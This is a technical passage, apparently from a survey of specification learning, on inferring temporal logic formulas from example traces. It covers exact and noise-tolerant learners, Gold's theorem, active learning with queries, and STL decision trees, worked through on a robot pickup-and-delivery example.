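Each stored formula defines the set of traces that satisfy it. The remaining task, called Boolean Set Cover, is to combine these sets by intersection and union into exactly the set of positive traces. Suppose Bolt had stopped at size four on the robot's sample, before it could find G(p → F d). It would already have X F d, which misclassifies only v3, and F G ¬p ("the last step is not a pickup"), which misclassifies only v2. Both hold on every positive trace, so X F d ∧ F G ¬p is consistent with the sample.

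This formula has size eight and accepts {p}{d}{p}{}, where the robot never delivers the second object. Stopping early therefore gives a longer formula and the wrong rule.

Boolean Set Cover is itself NP-complete, but it is easier to handle in practice, for two reasons:

- Without temporal operators, only the first bit of each row matters. One bit per trace replaces a whole row, and many formulas that differed at later steps become identical. On 780 test problems, this left about a third to a quarter as many formulas on average.
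- Bolt can drop any formula for which it has another that is no larger and classifies correctly at least the same traces. X F d makes F p ∧ F d unnecessary, for instance. It is smaller and wrong only about v3, while F p ∧ F d is wrong about both v1 and v3. Swapping one for the other in a combination of "and" and "or" can never make it worse.

Comparing every pair among millions of formulas would take too long, so Bolt compares each formula only with a few of the most accurate ones that are no larger. It then builds combinations in order of size and keeps the 100 most accurate at each size. If it has found no answer by size 70, it splits the sample, solves the parts and joins the results.

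Bathie and colleagues tested Bolt on 15,595 problems they had assembled, with traces of 16, 32 or 64 steps. Most have 5 to 100 traces per label. Each program had 60 seconds per problem.

| Kind of problem | Number | Solved by Scarlet | Solved by Bolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random conjunctions of formulas | 8,172 | 7,549 | 8,074 |
| Chains of "until" | 2,160 | 1,188 | 2,160 |
| Several events in any order | 1,800 | 1,304 | 1,082 |
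| One positive trace, with slightly altered copies as negatives | 500 | 3 | 304 |
| All problems, including other kinds | 15,595 | 11,468 | 14,374 |

Bolt was more than 100 times as fast as Scarlet on over 70% of the problems, and its formula was the same size or smaller on 98% of them. These percentages depend heavily on the mix of problems, since random conjunctions make up more than half of the collection. Scarlet did better on problems about events in any order, which suit its directed formulas.

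Of the 11,038 problems that both programs could run on, the graphics-processor program solved 10,948 and Bolt solved 10,259. Their average times were almost the same. The graphics-processor program could not run on the other 4,557 problems because it cannot handle traces of 64 or more steps. The two programs use different sets of operators, so comparing the sizes of their formulas means little.

Bathie and colleagues report formula sizes only as ratios to the shortest formula that any of the three programs found. Bolt's average ratio was 1.01 and Scarlet's was 1.15. These ratios would not show whether all three programs had missed the smallest formula. They also don't show whether a formula has six nodes or sixty, which is what matters to a reader.

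Without Boolean Set Cover, Bolt solved fewer problems, and it always either returned a smallest formula or ran out of time. Switching at a size larger than eight led to more timeouts, while switching at a smaller size left the number of solved problems about the same but made the formulas much longer.

### Learning with neural networks

Neural networks are another way to deal with the growing number of formulas. A program trains a network to separate the positive traces from the negative ones, then reads a formula off its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The 2021 paper *Learning Finite Linear Temporal Logic Specifications with a Specialized Neural Operator* describes one such system, NeuralLTLf. More recent learners use graph neural networks, which pass information along the connections of a graph.

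Neider and Roy explain why this design suits temporal logic. A trace is a simple graph in which each step has an arrow to the next. The network gives each step a list of numbers that can record which subformulas are true there. F φ is true at a step if φ is true there or F φ is true at the next step, so the network can compute it by passing information backwards from the end of the trace.

However, training can produce weights that do not correspond to any formula. Luo and colleagues extract a formula that approximates the network, so the two may classify some traces differently. Wan et al. (2024), in *End-to-End Learning of LTLf Formulae by Faithful LTLf Encoding*, restrict the network so that its learned weights translate directly into a formula. They report up to 7% better accuracy than earlier methods.

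Even a faithful translation guarantees only that the formula matches the network, so if the network misclassifies some of the traces, the formula does too. In their comparison of learners, Neider and Roy list no guarantee for either of these methods that the formula is consistent or small. They still consider such learners useful for large samples with errors in the labels, where a consistent formula may be undesirable.

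### What speed costs the reader

Bolt searches exhaustively for formulas up to size eight, so if it returns one in that range, no smaller formula is consistent with the sample. A larger answer may not be the smallest, and Bolt could return a formula of size 30 when one of size nine exists. But it shows that no formula of size eight or less is consistent with the sample, so an engineer who expected a simple rule can look for a wrong label or a missing proposition.

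Splitting the sample guarantees that Bolt will find a consistent formula, but not a small one. In the worst case, it keeps splitting until each part has one positive and one negative trace, finds a formula for each pair, and joins the formulas with "and" and "or". With 100 traces of each kind, it could have to join 10,000 formulas. The result would have the same form as the list of differences between traces that the search for small formulas was meant to avoid.

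## Missing negative examples and the choice of further ones

The learners described so far all need negative examples, which can be hard to get. In *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, Roy and colleagues point to medical devices and self-driving cars, where recording a failure may mean that somebody gets hurt. Someone who can only run a black-box system also gets no negative examples, because they see only what the system does. Users can't always supply them either. In *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020) observe that users can easily show a robot how to do a task, but get confused when asked to show how not to do it.

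Without negative examples, the smallest consistent formula is "true", which every trace satisfies. Removing that constant from the language helps little, because F p, F d and ¬d all have size two and fit the robot's three positive traces, so a search for the smallest formula stops there.

### What positive examples cannot settle

Gold's theorem of 1967 shows that this is more than a weakness of searching by size. Suppose that the right description is one of these:

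- there is a delivery at step 1
- there is a delivery in the first two steps
- there is a delivery in the first three steps, and so on without end
- there is a delivery at some step (F d)

Each description allows every trace the ones above it allow. The learner receives an endless list of positive traces, which eventually includes every trace the right description allows. After each trace, it outputs a description. It succeeds if its outputs eventually settle on the right description, even if it cannot detect when that has happened. Gold proved that no learner succeeds on every description in a family like this one.

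To see why, suppose that some learner does. We first show it traces with a delivery at step 1 until it answers "a delivery at step 1". It must eventually give this answer, because the list might contain only such traces. We then show it traces with a delivery in the first two steps until it answers "a delivery in the first two steps", and continue in this way, making sure that every trace with a delivery eventually appears. The whole list is then a proper list for F d, but the learner changes its answer infinitely often and so never settles on F d.

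Negative examples remove the difficulty. The learner can answer F d until it receives a negative trace that contains a delivery. If the right description is "a delivery in the first three steps", the trace {}{}{}{d} will eventually appear as a negative example, and the learner can then switch to the widest description that excludes it, which is the right one.

Roy and colleagues note that the theorem covers both DFAs and LTLf formulas. It is also well known from a debate about how children learn language. Johnson (2004) describes the argument that, if a child gets no negative information about her language, some other mechanism must keep her from learning a more permissive one, and that this mechanism must be innate. Whether or not the argument holds for children, its first half applies to the robot, where something other than the examples has to stop the learner from generalising too far.

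### A size limit and the narrowest fit

Roy and colleagues use two requirements that Florent Avellaneda and Alexandre Petrenko had already combined for automata in 2018. The formula may have at most n distinct subformulas, and no other formula within this limit may fit the positive examples and strictly imply it, that is, allow only some of the traces it allows. Both requirements are needed, because the size limit alone would still permit the formula "true", and the second requirement alone would lead to a formula that is true only of the recorded traces.

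One of their algorithms finds such a formula by generating negative examples. It starts with the hypothesis "true". A solver then repeatedly proposes a formula that fits the positive examples and the negative examples generated so far.

- If the proposal strictly implies the hypothesis, it becomes the new hypothesis. The algorithm adds a negative example that the old hypothesis allows and the new one excludes.
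- If the proposal allows some trace that the hypothesis excludes, the algorithm adds that trace as a negative example, which rules out the proposal.
- If the two are equivalent, the algorithm crosses the proposal off.

The search ends when the solver finds no further candidate. (The preprint's pseudocode swaps the traces for the first two cases, but its text assigns them correctly.) An invented negative example is never one of the recorded traces, because it violates a formula that all the recorded traces satisfy.

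For the robot's traces u1 = {p}{d}, u2 = {}{p}{}{d} and u3 = {p}{d}{}, with a size limit of three, the search could go like this:

| Hypothesis | Proposal | Outcome | Invented negative example |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | F d | new hypothesis | {} |
| F d | F p | ruled out | {p} |
| F d | X F d | new hypothesis | {d} |
| X F d | X true | ruled out | {}{} |
| X F d | F X d | equivalent, crossed off | none |

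The result is X F d, "there is a delivery after the first step". If the solver had made other proposals, the result could have been ¬d or p ∨ X p, which are just as narrow.

The robot's actual rule allows three of the four invented examples, {}, {d} and {}{}, because the robot picks nothing up in them and so has nothing to deliver. The formula X F d is therefore too narrow, since it rejects runs in which the robot is idle. It is also too wide, because it accepts the negative trace v3.

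With a size limit of five, the algorithm can return the right rule, G(p → F d). The rule is false of the three negative traces, so any formula that implies it is false of them too. If such a formula also fits the positive traces, it fits all six, and G(p → F d) is the only formula of size five or less that does. But the algorithm may still miss the rule, because once F d is the hypothesis, every later hypothesis must imply F d, and G(p → F d) does not.

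More positive examples reduce this danger. Only finitely many formulas lie within the size limit, so enough positive traces can eliminate every formula that excludes a permitted run. The remaining formulas all allow at least what the right rule allows, and the narrowest of them is the right rule. Gold's theorem doesn't rule this out, because his family of descriptions has no size limit. But the user has to choose a limit large enough to include the right rule. With a limit of three, adding {}, {d} and {p,d} as positive examples leaves the robot's learner with only the formula "true".

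Roy and colleagues tested two versions of their method on 12 common LTL patterns, with 10,000 positive traces for each. The better version returned a formula at least as specific as the true pattern in five cases, and the other version in three. In the remaining cases, the formula allowed some run that the pattern forbids. At least two of the patterns, as written, exceed the size limit of ten. The better version also looked for differences only within eight steps, so it could miss a more specific formula. On simulated drone flights, the method found some readable regularities, such as "a change in yaw angle always comes with a change in roll angle". Such a regularity describes the recorded flights and is not necessarily a requirement.

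Gavran and colleagues instead generate negative examples by assuming that someone who demonstrates a task stops as soon as it is done and takes no unnecessary actions. Every shorter beginning of the demonstration is then a negative example, and so is every copy with some actions left out. For u2, these include {}{p}{} and {}{}{}{d}. The labels are right if the task is "pick something up and then deliver it", but wrong for the rule "every pickup is followed by a delivery", which the one-step beginning {} already satisfies.

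### Sets of examples that determine a formula

A different question is whether any finite set of labelled traces, however well chosen, is enough to identify a formula. In the terminology of ten Cate and colleagues, a set uniquely characterises a formula within a class if every formula in the class that fits the set is equivalent to that formula. Any consistent learner for the class would then return the right answer. This is a stronger requirement than the earlier one, that the examples work for just one suitable learner, such as one that searches by size.

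For instance, the positive trace {p}{p} and the negative traces {}{p} and {p}{} characterise p ∧ X p among the formulas built from X and ∧. If the class also allows ∨, these traces no longer characterise it, because (p ∧ X p) ∨ d also fits them.

The main result for finite traces covers every choice of operators that includes at least one temporal operator, with two or more propositions. Let "later" stand for X F, "at some later step". Every formula in the class has a characterising set exactly if the operators all come from one of these six lists:

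- later, X, ∧, true
- F, ∨, true, false
- F, ¬, true, false
- F, later, X, true
- X, ¬
- later, ¬

None of the lists contains "until", and none contains both ∧ and ∨. Even with only F and ∧, some formulas can't be singled out by any finite set of examples. One is F(p ∧ d), "at some step the robot both picks up and delivers", which can't be separated from every chain of the form F(p ∧ F(d ∧ F(p ∧ …))). Since F includes the present step, a single step {p,d} satisfies the whole chain. A trace without such a step needs at least one step per link to satisfy it. A chain with more links than the longest example has steps therefore agrees with F(p ∧ d) on every example.

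The robot's rule, like F d, has no characterising set within the whole logic, for the reason given earlier. The six traces therefore determine it only together with a limit on size.

The infinite trace ({p}{d})^ω, used as a negative example, rules out all the chains at once, because it satisfies every chain but not F(p ∧ d). Ten Cate and colleagues also allow traces that continue after an infinite stretch. With these, every formula built from "later", ∧, ∨ and the constants has a finite characterising set, but this no longer holds if negation or X is added. The set they construct can have a total size doubly exponential in the size of the formula.

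They also propose schematic examples, which are patterns with repetition that stand for many finite traces. Three of them determine the robot's rule among all LTLf formulas:

- Positive: anything, then a step with a delivery, then only steps without a pickup.
- Positive: only steps without a pickup.
- Negative: anything, then a step with a pickup and no delivery, then only steps without a delivery.

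Every possible run matches either a positive pattern or the negative one, and no run matches both kinds, so the labels classify every run. But a person who labels a pattern must judge infinitely many runs at once, which is close to writing the rule oneself. Ten Cate and colleagues suspect that schematic examples are not enough for some LTL formulas, but they have not proved it.

### Asking for the label of a chosen trace

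If the learner can request labels, it can choose informative traces instead of waiting for them to occur. In classical active learning, which goes back to Dana Angluin's 1987 work on automata, the teacher must also judge whether a hypothesis is correct and give a counterexample if it isn't. A person who could do this would already know the system's behaviour well enough to have little need for the learner.

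Gavran and colleagues' tool, LtlTalk, only asks people to judge behaviour. In their example, a user asks a robot to "take one red item" and demonstrates it once. The tool generates a few candidate formulas, including "one red item", "one item of any colour" and "every red item". It then shows the robot taking a green item, which the user rejects, and later the robot taking one of two red items, which the user accepts. These answers leave only "one red item". Most of the tasks they tried took fewer than four questions. However, the tool generates only a limited number of candidates, so the right formula may not be among them.

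Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, avoid this by keeping the whole version space, which consists of all formulas up to a given size and nesting depth that agree with the labels so far. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. The teacher labels some initial traces, ten in the experiments. The learner collects all consistent formulas and takes a smallest one as its hypothesis.
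2. It picks a rival from the version space and looks for a trace on which the rival and the hypothesis disagree.
3. If there is no such trace, the two are equivalent, and the learner drops the rival without asking anything.
4. Otherwise the teacher labels the trace. If the hypothesis got it wrong, the rival takes its place. The learner then removes every formula that the label contradicts.
5. The learner stops when no remaining rival differs from the hypothesis.

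The program first searches a stock of short traces for one that distinguishes the two formulas. If it finds none, it builds a trace step by step, recording what each formula still requires of the remaining steps. For example, if the formulas are p U d and F d, then after an idle step p U d can no longer come true, but F d still requires a delivery. A delivery at the next step makes F d true, so the trace {}{d} distinguishes them.

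Each query removes at least one candidate because the hypothesis and the rival disagree about the trace, so one of them is wrong whatever the teacher answers. The right formula agrees with every correct label, so it is never removed. If it was in the version space at the start, the learner ends with it or an equivalent formula. The number of queries is at most one less than the number of inequivalent formulas.

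That limit can run into the millions, but one label usually removes many formulas. After the robot's first four traces, for example, the smallest candidates were X F d and F G d. Both are false on the one-step trace {}, while G(p → F d) is true. If a person labels this trace positive because the robot has picked nothing up, that label eliminates both candidates.

### Results with a simulated teacher

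Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 target formulas, with a program as the teacher. For 20 of the targets, the learner could ask about any trace. The other 16 belonged to four simulated environments, including a taxi and a small office, where it could ask only about traces that can occur in the environment. When the learner compared the hypothesis with every rival, it identified the target in all 180 runs, five per target.

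On average, the learner needed 16.2 labels for free traces and 12.5 in the environments, which Roy and Huang report as 6.2 and 2.5 more than the ten initial ones. The 2.5 is probably too low a count of the new questions the learner asked. Some environment runs used only five labels in total, presumably because repeated initial traces were counted once.

Targets of size seven took 21 labels on average, although the program generated about four million formulas for each. Halving four million repeatedly takes roughly that many steps to reach one. Memory is a tighter constraint than the number of questions. The program relied on the target's size being known to within one, and raising the size limit from eight to nine increased the running time for one target of size seven to 70 seconds and the memory to 3.4 gigabytes.

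To reduce computation, another version compared the hypothesis with only three rivals at a time and stopped if none of them led to a question. It succeeded in 92 of 100 runs with free traces but only 40 of 80 in the environments, when it took the smallest rivals first. Every failure occurred because the three rivals were equivalent to the hypothesis or led to no question, while others further down the list would have exposed the mistake.

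In the environments, "identified" means only that the learned formula agrees with the target on every feasible run, so it may be a different formula. In the taxi environment, for example, "the passenger eventually arrives" and "the taxi picks the passenger up and the passenger then arrives" are indistinguishable, because nobody can arrive without a pickup. The learner returned the target itself in 85 of the 100 free runs but only 30 of the 80 environment runs. The difference between the learned formula and the target may matter if someone later applies the formula to a different environment.

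### Hints in ordinary language

A negative label marks a run as bad without giving the reason, so Roy and Huang let the teacher add a hint. The teacher can name the type of problem, such as a missing event or events in the wrong order, or state a requirement that every good run must meet.

Their main example is a stricter version of the robot's rule, in which every pickup needs a later delivery with no other pickup in between. The teacher hints that a delivery should follow a pickup, which becomes G(p → F d). This formula holds for every good run but omits the ban on a second pickup before the delivery. The learner needed 16 labels with the hint and 20 without it.

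The average savings were smaller. When the learner used correct hints about the problem type to decide which formulas to search first, the number of labels fell by 10% for free traces and 16% in the environments.

Wrong hints can do serious harm if the learner uses them to guide its search, because it may find a consistent formula in the wrong part of the search space and stop there. Its success rate then fell to 74 of 100 free runs and 43 of 80 environment runs. Wrong hints did not harm the exhaustive version when they only changed the order in which it compared rival formulas. Since correct hints save only one or two labels, this safer use seems preferable unless the teacher is very reliable. The experiments also assumed a correct translation from English into logic, which is itself hard to produce.

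### Testing the finished formula

The guarantee of identification fails if the right formula is larger than the size limit. Roy and Huang therefore add a test that works for any formula. Once the learner has its final formula, it draws P new traces at random and gets their labels.

As in the earlier counting argument, a formula whose error is greater than ε gets all P traces right with probability at most

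(1 − ε)^P ≤ e^(−εP).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives P = ln(1/δ)/ε. For an error of 5% and a confidence of 99%, this is ln(100)/0.05, or 93 traces when rounded up. Solving (1 − ε)^P = δ directly gives 90.

This bound does not depend on the number of candidate formulas, because the learner chooses the formula before it sees the test traces. For an error of 10% with 95% confidence, 30 fresh traces are enough, whereas the earlier bound for every formula of up to five nodes required 109. Even so, 90 labels is several times what the learner needed to find the formula, and a person would have to supply them all.

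Passing the test means only that errors are rare among traces drawn in the same way. Roy and Huang applied it to the formulas from the less demanding version. With free traces, 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas. In the environments, 60 tests exposed 3 of 135 wrong formulas, and 300 tests exposed 21. The undetected formulas erred on at most 0.2% of random runs, well within the promised error rate. But their errors might show up all the time with an agent that pursues a goal, because they occur in situations that an agent moving at random seldom gets far enough to reach.

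### People as teachers

Roy and Huang did not test human teachers. An older paper, *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), reports a study in which 27 people taught a robot to set a dinner table. Each person gave two demonstrations and then judged three runs that the robot chose. The program assigned a probability to each candidate formula and looked for the run whose chance of being acceptable was closest to one half. If it was still unclear whether the plate had to come before the bowl, for instance, the robot could place the bowl alone and have the person judge the result.

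After this training, the robot set the table correctly in all three test runs for each person. The true formula was the most probable one for 14 of the 21 people who taught the first task, but for only two of six in the second task, where some cutlery was optional and one plate was forbidden. So in 11 of 27 cases the robot behaved correctly even though its most probable formula was wrong. Three correct runs are therefore weak evidence that this formula is right, because the robot used all the candidate formulas in planning and tried to satisfy many of them at once.

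The study had no group that taught by demonstration alone, so it does not show how much the robot's questions helped. Shah and colleagues made that comparison only in simulation, where learning from demonstrations alone often led to confidence in the wrong formula. They suggest that repeated, identical demonstrations made overly strict formulas look probable. Asking for judgements gave formulas closer to the true one.

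In both projects, the learner assumes that the teacher's judgements are always right. Roy and Huang's learner deletes every formula that contradicts a label, so a single mislabelled trace permanently eliminates the right formula.

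## Accepting errors in exchange for a shorter description

A single wrong label makes the right rule inconsistent with the sample. An exact learner then has to return some other formula, often a longer one that makes an exception for the mislabelled trace. Suppose that a large sample follows the robot's rule, G(p → F d), except that someone has labelled the trace v1 = {d}{p} positive. The formula

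G(p → F d) ∨ (d ∧ X(p ∧ ¬X true))

makes such an exception. Its second part means "a delivery at step 1, a pickup at step 2 and no step 3". The formula has size 12, and seven of its subformulas serve only to describe the mistake. A longer mislabelled trace can need a longer exception.

The alternative is to let the formula misclassify a few traces. Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data*, define the loss of a formula φ on a sample S = (P, N) as the share of traces it gets wrong:

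loss(S, φ) = (traces in P that violate φ + traces in N that satisfy φ) / (|P| + |N|).

A consistent formula has loss zero. The best accuracy that any formula can reach at each size gives a size-accuracy curve. For the robot's six traces it looks like this:

| Size | A best formula | Traces it gets wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | u2, v2, v3 | 3 of 6 |
| 2 | F d | v1, v3 | 4 of 6 |
| 3 | X F d | v3 | 5 of 6 |
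| 4 | F G ¬p | v2 | 5 of 6 |
| 5 | G(p → F d) | none | 6 of 6 |

The curve is flat between sizes three and four, and the right rule appears at size five. Someone who stopped as soon as an extra node brought no improvement would therefore settle for X F d, "there is a delivery after the first step".

### Six ways to get one label wrong

If v1 is labelled positive, the counts for sizes one to six become 3, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 6. F d now gets every label right except v3's. With the robot's usual operators, the smallest formulas that fit all six labels have size six, and one of them is p → G(p → F d). It requires a delivery after every pickup only if the run begins with a pickup, which exempts v1. The right rule gets five of the six labels right, the same as F d.

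Any of the other five labels could be wrong instead, and in those cases the smallest consistent formula does not get longer:

| Wrong label | A consistent formula | Size |
|---|---|---|
| u1 | X X ¬p | 4 |
| u2 | G(p → X d) | 5 |
| u3 | F G d | 3 |
| v2 | F G ¬p | 4 |
| v3 | X F d | 3 |

The formula G(p → X d), "a delivery comes directly after every pickup", even looks like a sensible rule, so a short formula is no evidence that the labels are right. In a larger sample, other traces would rule out most of these accidental fits, and the learner would more often need a long exception.

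### Letting the solver give up some labels

Gaglione and colleagues adapt the SAT encoding for a MaxSAT solver, the kind that ATLAS uses. The hard, or required, constraints ensure that the variables describe a proper formula and that the truth values follow from it. A solver that could break them might return something that is not a formula or miscalculate a formula's truth value on a trace. Each trace's label is a soft, or optional, constraint.

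Each soft constraint has weight 1/|S|, so the total weight of the satisfied ones equals the accuracy. The user chooses a tolerated loss κ. The program tries formula sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops at the first size where the solver reaches an accuracy of at least 1 − κ. The resulting formula is as small as possible for a loss of at most κ, and no formula of the same size has a lower loss.

Gaglione and colleagues tested this on 148 samples of 12 to 1,000 traces, generated from 12 common LTL patterns. In a second version of each sample, they flipped up to 5% of the labels. Each program had 900 seconds per sample.

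| Learner | Timeouts, clean labels | Average size | Timeouts, flipped labels | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact SAT | 36 | 3.76 | 124 | 5.96 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.001 | 47 | 3.47 | 130 | 4.89 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.05 | 27 | 2.86 | 87 | 2.95 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.1 | 26 | 2.59 | 40 | 2.54 |

Flipping a few labels made the exact learner fail on most samples, while the MaxSAT learner with an error tolerance of κ = 0.1 failed on about a quarter. The MaxSAT learner is faster at this tolerance because it can stop at a smaller description. With κ = 0.001, which allows almost no errors, it was slower than the ordinary solver.

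The sizes on clean labels are less reassuring, because a higher κ still gave shorter formulas even though there were no errors to correct. Nine of the 12 patterns have size five or more, so average sizes around 2.5 suggest that the learner often stopped before it reached the original pattern. Gaglione and colleagues compare running times and sizes, but not how often each program recovered that pattern.

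The right κ depends on the share of wrong labels, which the user rarely knows. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the correct rule has a loss of 5%. A κ below 5% forces the learner to fit some of the wrong labels, and a κ above 5% lets it drop parts of the rule that matter in only a few traces. It seems safer to run the program with several values of κ and look at the whole curve than to rely on one value, though the robot's sample shows that the curve can also be misleading.

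Neider and Roy expect that almost all solver-based methods could relax consistency in similar ways, and they list Scarlet and the graphics-processor learner among the programs that already accept noisy data.

### Decision trees that stop early

Neider and Gavran's decision trees, which combine short LTL formulas, must classify every example correctly. Neider and Gavran therefore switched off pruning, the usual step that removes branches of little value.

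Gaglione and colleagues stop growing their trees early. At each node, the MaxSAT learner searches for a small formula that separates the remaining traces reasonably well. Traces that satisfy the formula go down one branch and the rest go down the other. A branch ends when the minority class makes up at most a fraction κ of its traces, and all of them then get the majority label. Each branch therefore misclassifies at most a fraction κ of its traces, and so does the whole tree.

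With X F d at the root, for example, the robot's traces v1 and v2 go down the "no" branch, which ends with the answer "negative". The "yes" branch contains u1, u2, u3 and v3. One of these four traces is negative, so with κ = 0.25 the tree stops growing and is equivalent to X F d. With a smaller κ, a second node could test F G ¬p, which excludes v3. The tree would then be equivalent to X F d ∧ F G ¬p, the same consistent but wrong formula as in the Bolt example.

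Plain accuracy is a poor criterion for choosing the formula at a node. If a sample has one positive trace and 99 negative ones, the formula "false" is 99% accurate but sends every trace down the same branch, so the tree never separates the positive trace from the rest. Gaglione and colleagues therefore give the positive traces half of the total weight and the negative traces the other half, however many there are of each, so "false" scores only 50%. Any accuracy figure for rare failures can mislead in the same way.

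The trees were faster, but the formulas they encode were much longer. When each node had to reach a score of only 0.6, the program ran out of time on 38 of the 148 samples with flipped labels, and the formulas had an average size of 56.55. Requiring a score of 0.8 reduced the average size to 7.05 but raised the number of timeouts to 85. A method that tolerates errors can still produce a long description if it combines many low-scoring parts.

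### Weighing fit against prior plausibility

Bayesian inference replaces the fixed tolerance with a trade-off. It gives each candidate formula a prior probability, which is how plausible the formula is before seeing the traces, and a likelihood, which measures how well the formula fits them. It then ranks the candidates by the product of the two.

Kim and colleagues build candidate formulas from seven templates, including "eventually", "at most once" and "response". Each candidate applies one template to one or more choices of propositions and joins the results with "and". A candidate's prior probability falls with each additional part, and the designer can give more weight to preferred templates or propositions. The likelihood is multiplied by 0.99 for each correctly classified trace and by 0.01 for each misclassified one. A wrong label therefore makes the right formula less probable but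 cannot eliminate it.

With these settings, fitting the traces matters much more than keeping the description short. Classifying one more trace correctly multiplies the likelihood by 99. In the experiments, each additional part multiplies the prior by 0.7, so one more correctly classified trace justifies up to 12 more parts. The limited choice of templates does more than the length penalty to keep the learner from writing exceptions for individual traces.

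When v1 is mislabelled in the robot's sample, no candidate fits all six traces, but three single-part candidates fit five: "there is a delivery", "the robot has at most one period of picking up" and "every pickup has a later delivery". With equal weights for all templates and propositions, the three are equally probable. The traces do not break the tie, but a designer who expects response rules can break it by giving the response template more weight.

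The program draws candidate formulas at random, favouring probable ones, and returns several. Kim and colleagues tested it on six planning domains with 20 positive and 20 negative traces per problem. Its formulas had average accuracies between 0.94 and 1.00, and it took at most about five seconds, while Neider and Gavran's learner often failed to finish in five minutes. But every target came from one of the seven templates, so the program could always choose the right kind of formula.

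They also swapped some of the traces between the two groups. With a quarter of them swapped, the learned formulas still had an average accuracy above 0.9 on the original labels. Performance fell sharply once more than 40% were swapped. Simple arithmetic explains this pattern. If a share η of the labels is flipped at random, a formula whose real error is e has an expected measured error of

η + e(1 − 2η).

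Random label flips raise the measured error of good formulas and shrink the differences between formulas, but on average they do not change the formulas' ranking. At η = 0.25, the right rule has a measured error of 25%, and a formula whose true error is 20% has a measured error of 35%, a difference of four traces in 40. At η = 0.4, the difference is 1.6 traces, which chance can easily reverse.

The formula applies only to random mistakes. If the person who labels the robot's runs never notices a second pickup, all runs like v3 are labelled positive. A rule that ignores second pickups then has the lowest measured error, and collecting more data only adds evidence for it.

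In a more realistic test, an expert had divided 24 simulated air combat missions into 16 successes and eight failures. Within a second, the program found ten formulas that each classified 23 missions correctly. One was that friendly losses always stay below 25% and nobody ever shoots at the strike aircraft. The remaining error came from the description language, not the labels, because a perfect formula would have needed parts from different templates, which the program could not combine.

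*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) takes a similar approach to tasks that a person demonstrates. It uses three templates. The inferred specification was up to 90% similar to the true one in tasks where the true one was known, including setting a real dinner table.

### Errors in the traces themselves

Sometimes the label is right but the recording is wrong. A sensor may miss a pickup, or a data packet may get lost. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, from July 2026, assumes that a recorded trace differs from the real one in at most k entries, where an entry is the truth value of one proposition at one step. With k = 1, the real run behind v2 = {p}{} could be any of these:

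{p}{}, {}{}, {p,d}{}, {p}{p}, {p}{d}.

The learner treats these versions as a group. A formula fits the group if it has the right truth value on at least one version. The learner looks for a small formula that fits most groups, and here too the user limits the share of groups it may fail to fit.

This helps with a trace like v1 = {d}{p} if it really belongs among the positive examples. One of its versions is {d}{p,d}, where the sensor missed a second delivery. This version satisfies the right rule, G(p → F d), so the rule needs no exception for v1.

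But requiring only one version in each group to fit gives the learner a lot of freedom. With k = 1 and the robot's original labels, the formula p, "the run starts with a pickup", fits all six groups. It is already right about u1, u3 and v1. It becomes right about u2 when a pickup is added to the first step, and about v2 and v3 when their first pickup is removed. Requiring every version to fit would be too strict, because {p}{d} and {p}{} are versions of each other and have opposite labels.

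The paper's own results show the same tendency towards overly simple formulas. One target was G((hot ∧ occupied) → X AC), which means that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step. In three of four tests, the method returned G(AC → occupied), which means that the air conditioning runs only when the room is occupied. This reverses the direction of the rule and omits the temperature. In six further tests on common patterns, the method learned ¬x₀ instead of G ¬x₀ and x₀ instead of F x₀. None of the ten formulas is equivalent to its target, though several keep more of the target's structure than the formulas from the two MaxSAT learners used for comparison. The paper presents these results as preliminary.

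*Uncertainty-Aware Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2021) deals with the corresponding problem for continuous signals, where each reading is known only to lie within some interval.

A trace can also be accurate but leave out what matters. *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (Ho, Krishna and Madnani, 2026) gives the example of a scheduler that starts and finishes two tasks. In a good run the first task takes 3.5 units of time, and in a bad run it takes 12.5 and misses its deadline. Without the times, both runs contain the same events in the same order, so every LTL formula misclassifies one of them. A tolerant learner would accept this as noise. Ho and colleagues instead compare the delays, add propositions such as "this event happened at most four time units ago", and pass the enriched traces to Bolt. Misclassified traces may share a cause that nobody recorded, so they are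 worth examining before being accepted as errors.

### Trees and networks for continuous signals

Learners for STL, which describes signals through thresholds and time intervals, are usually designed to allow some misclassification. Sensor readings are noisy, and the signals of good and bad runs often overlap. A formula that separates them perfectly may need thresholds that fit only the readings in the sample.

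In an STL decision tree, each node starts from a template such as G[a,b](x > c) or F[a,b](x > c). The program tries the templates in turn and chooses the threshold c and the interval [a,b] that best separate the classes. A common measure of separation is Gini impurity. If a share q of the traces at a node is positive, the impurity is 2q(1 − q), which is 0.5 for an even mixture and 0 for a single class.

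Suppose a robot completes its task in 100 runs and fails in another 100, and b is its battery level. The program finds that G[0,30](b > 20), "the battery stays above 20% for 30 minutes", is true of 90 successes and 20 failures. The average impurity of the two branches, weighted by the number of runs, is 0.25, down from 0.5 at the root. In the "yes" branch, a second node tests F[20,30](b > 50), "the battery is above 50% at some time in the last ten minutes", which is true of 85 of the 90 successes and 5 of the 20 failures.

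| Depth of the tree | Misclassified runs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0, always answer "success" | 100 of 200 | 50% |
| 1 | 30 of 200 | 15% |
| 2 | 20 of 200 | 10% |

The tree of depth two corresponds to the formula G[0,30](b > 20) ∧ F[20,30](b > 50). More nodes could reduce the error further, but each new node is learned from fewer runs. Gaglione and colleagues note that an early method of this kind, by Bombara and others in 2016, can reach any desired error on the sample but takes its node formulas from a fixed set.

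A solver can search for the structure as well, though at considerable cost. Gaglione, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Temporal Logic Properties*, describe a robot that pushes objects and had learned four strategies. To characterise one of them, they used 150 of its runs as positive examples and 150 runs of the other strategies as negative ones. Writing s₀ and s₅ for two of the robot's signals, they report:

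| Formula | Size as reported | Misclassified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| F[1,3)(s₀ = 0) | 2 | 19.33% | 37 seconds |
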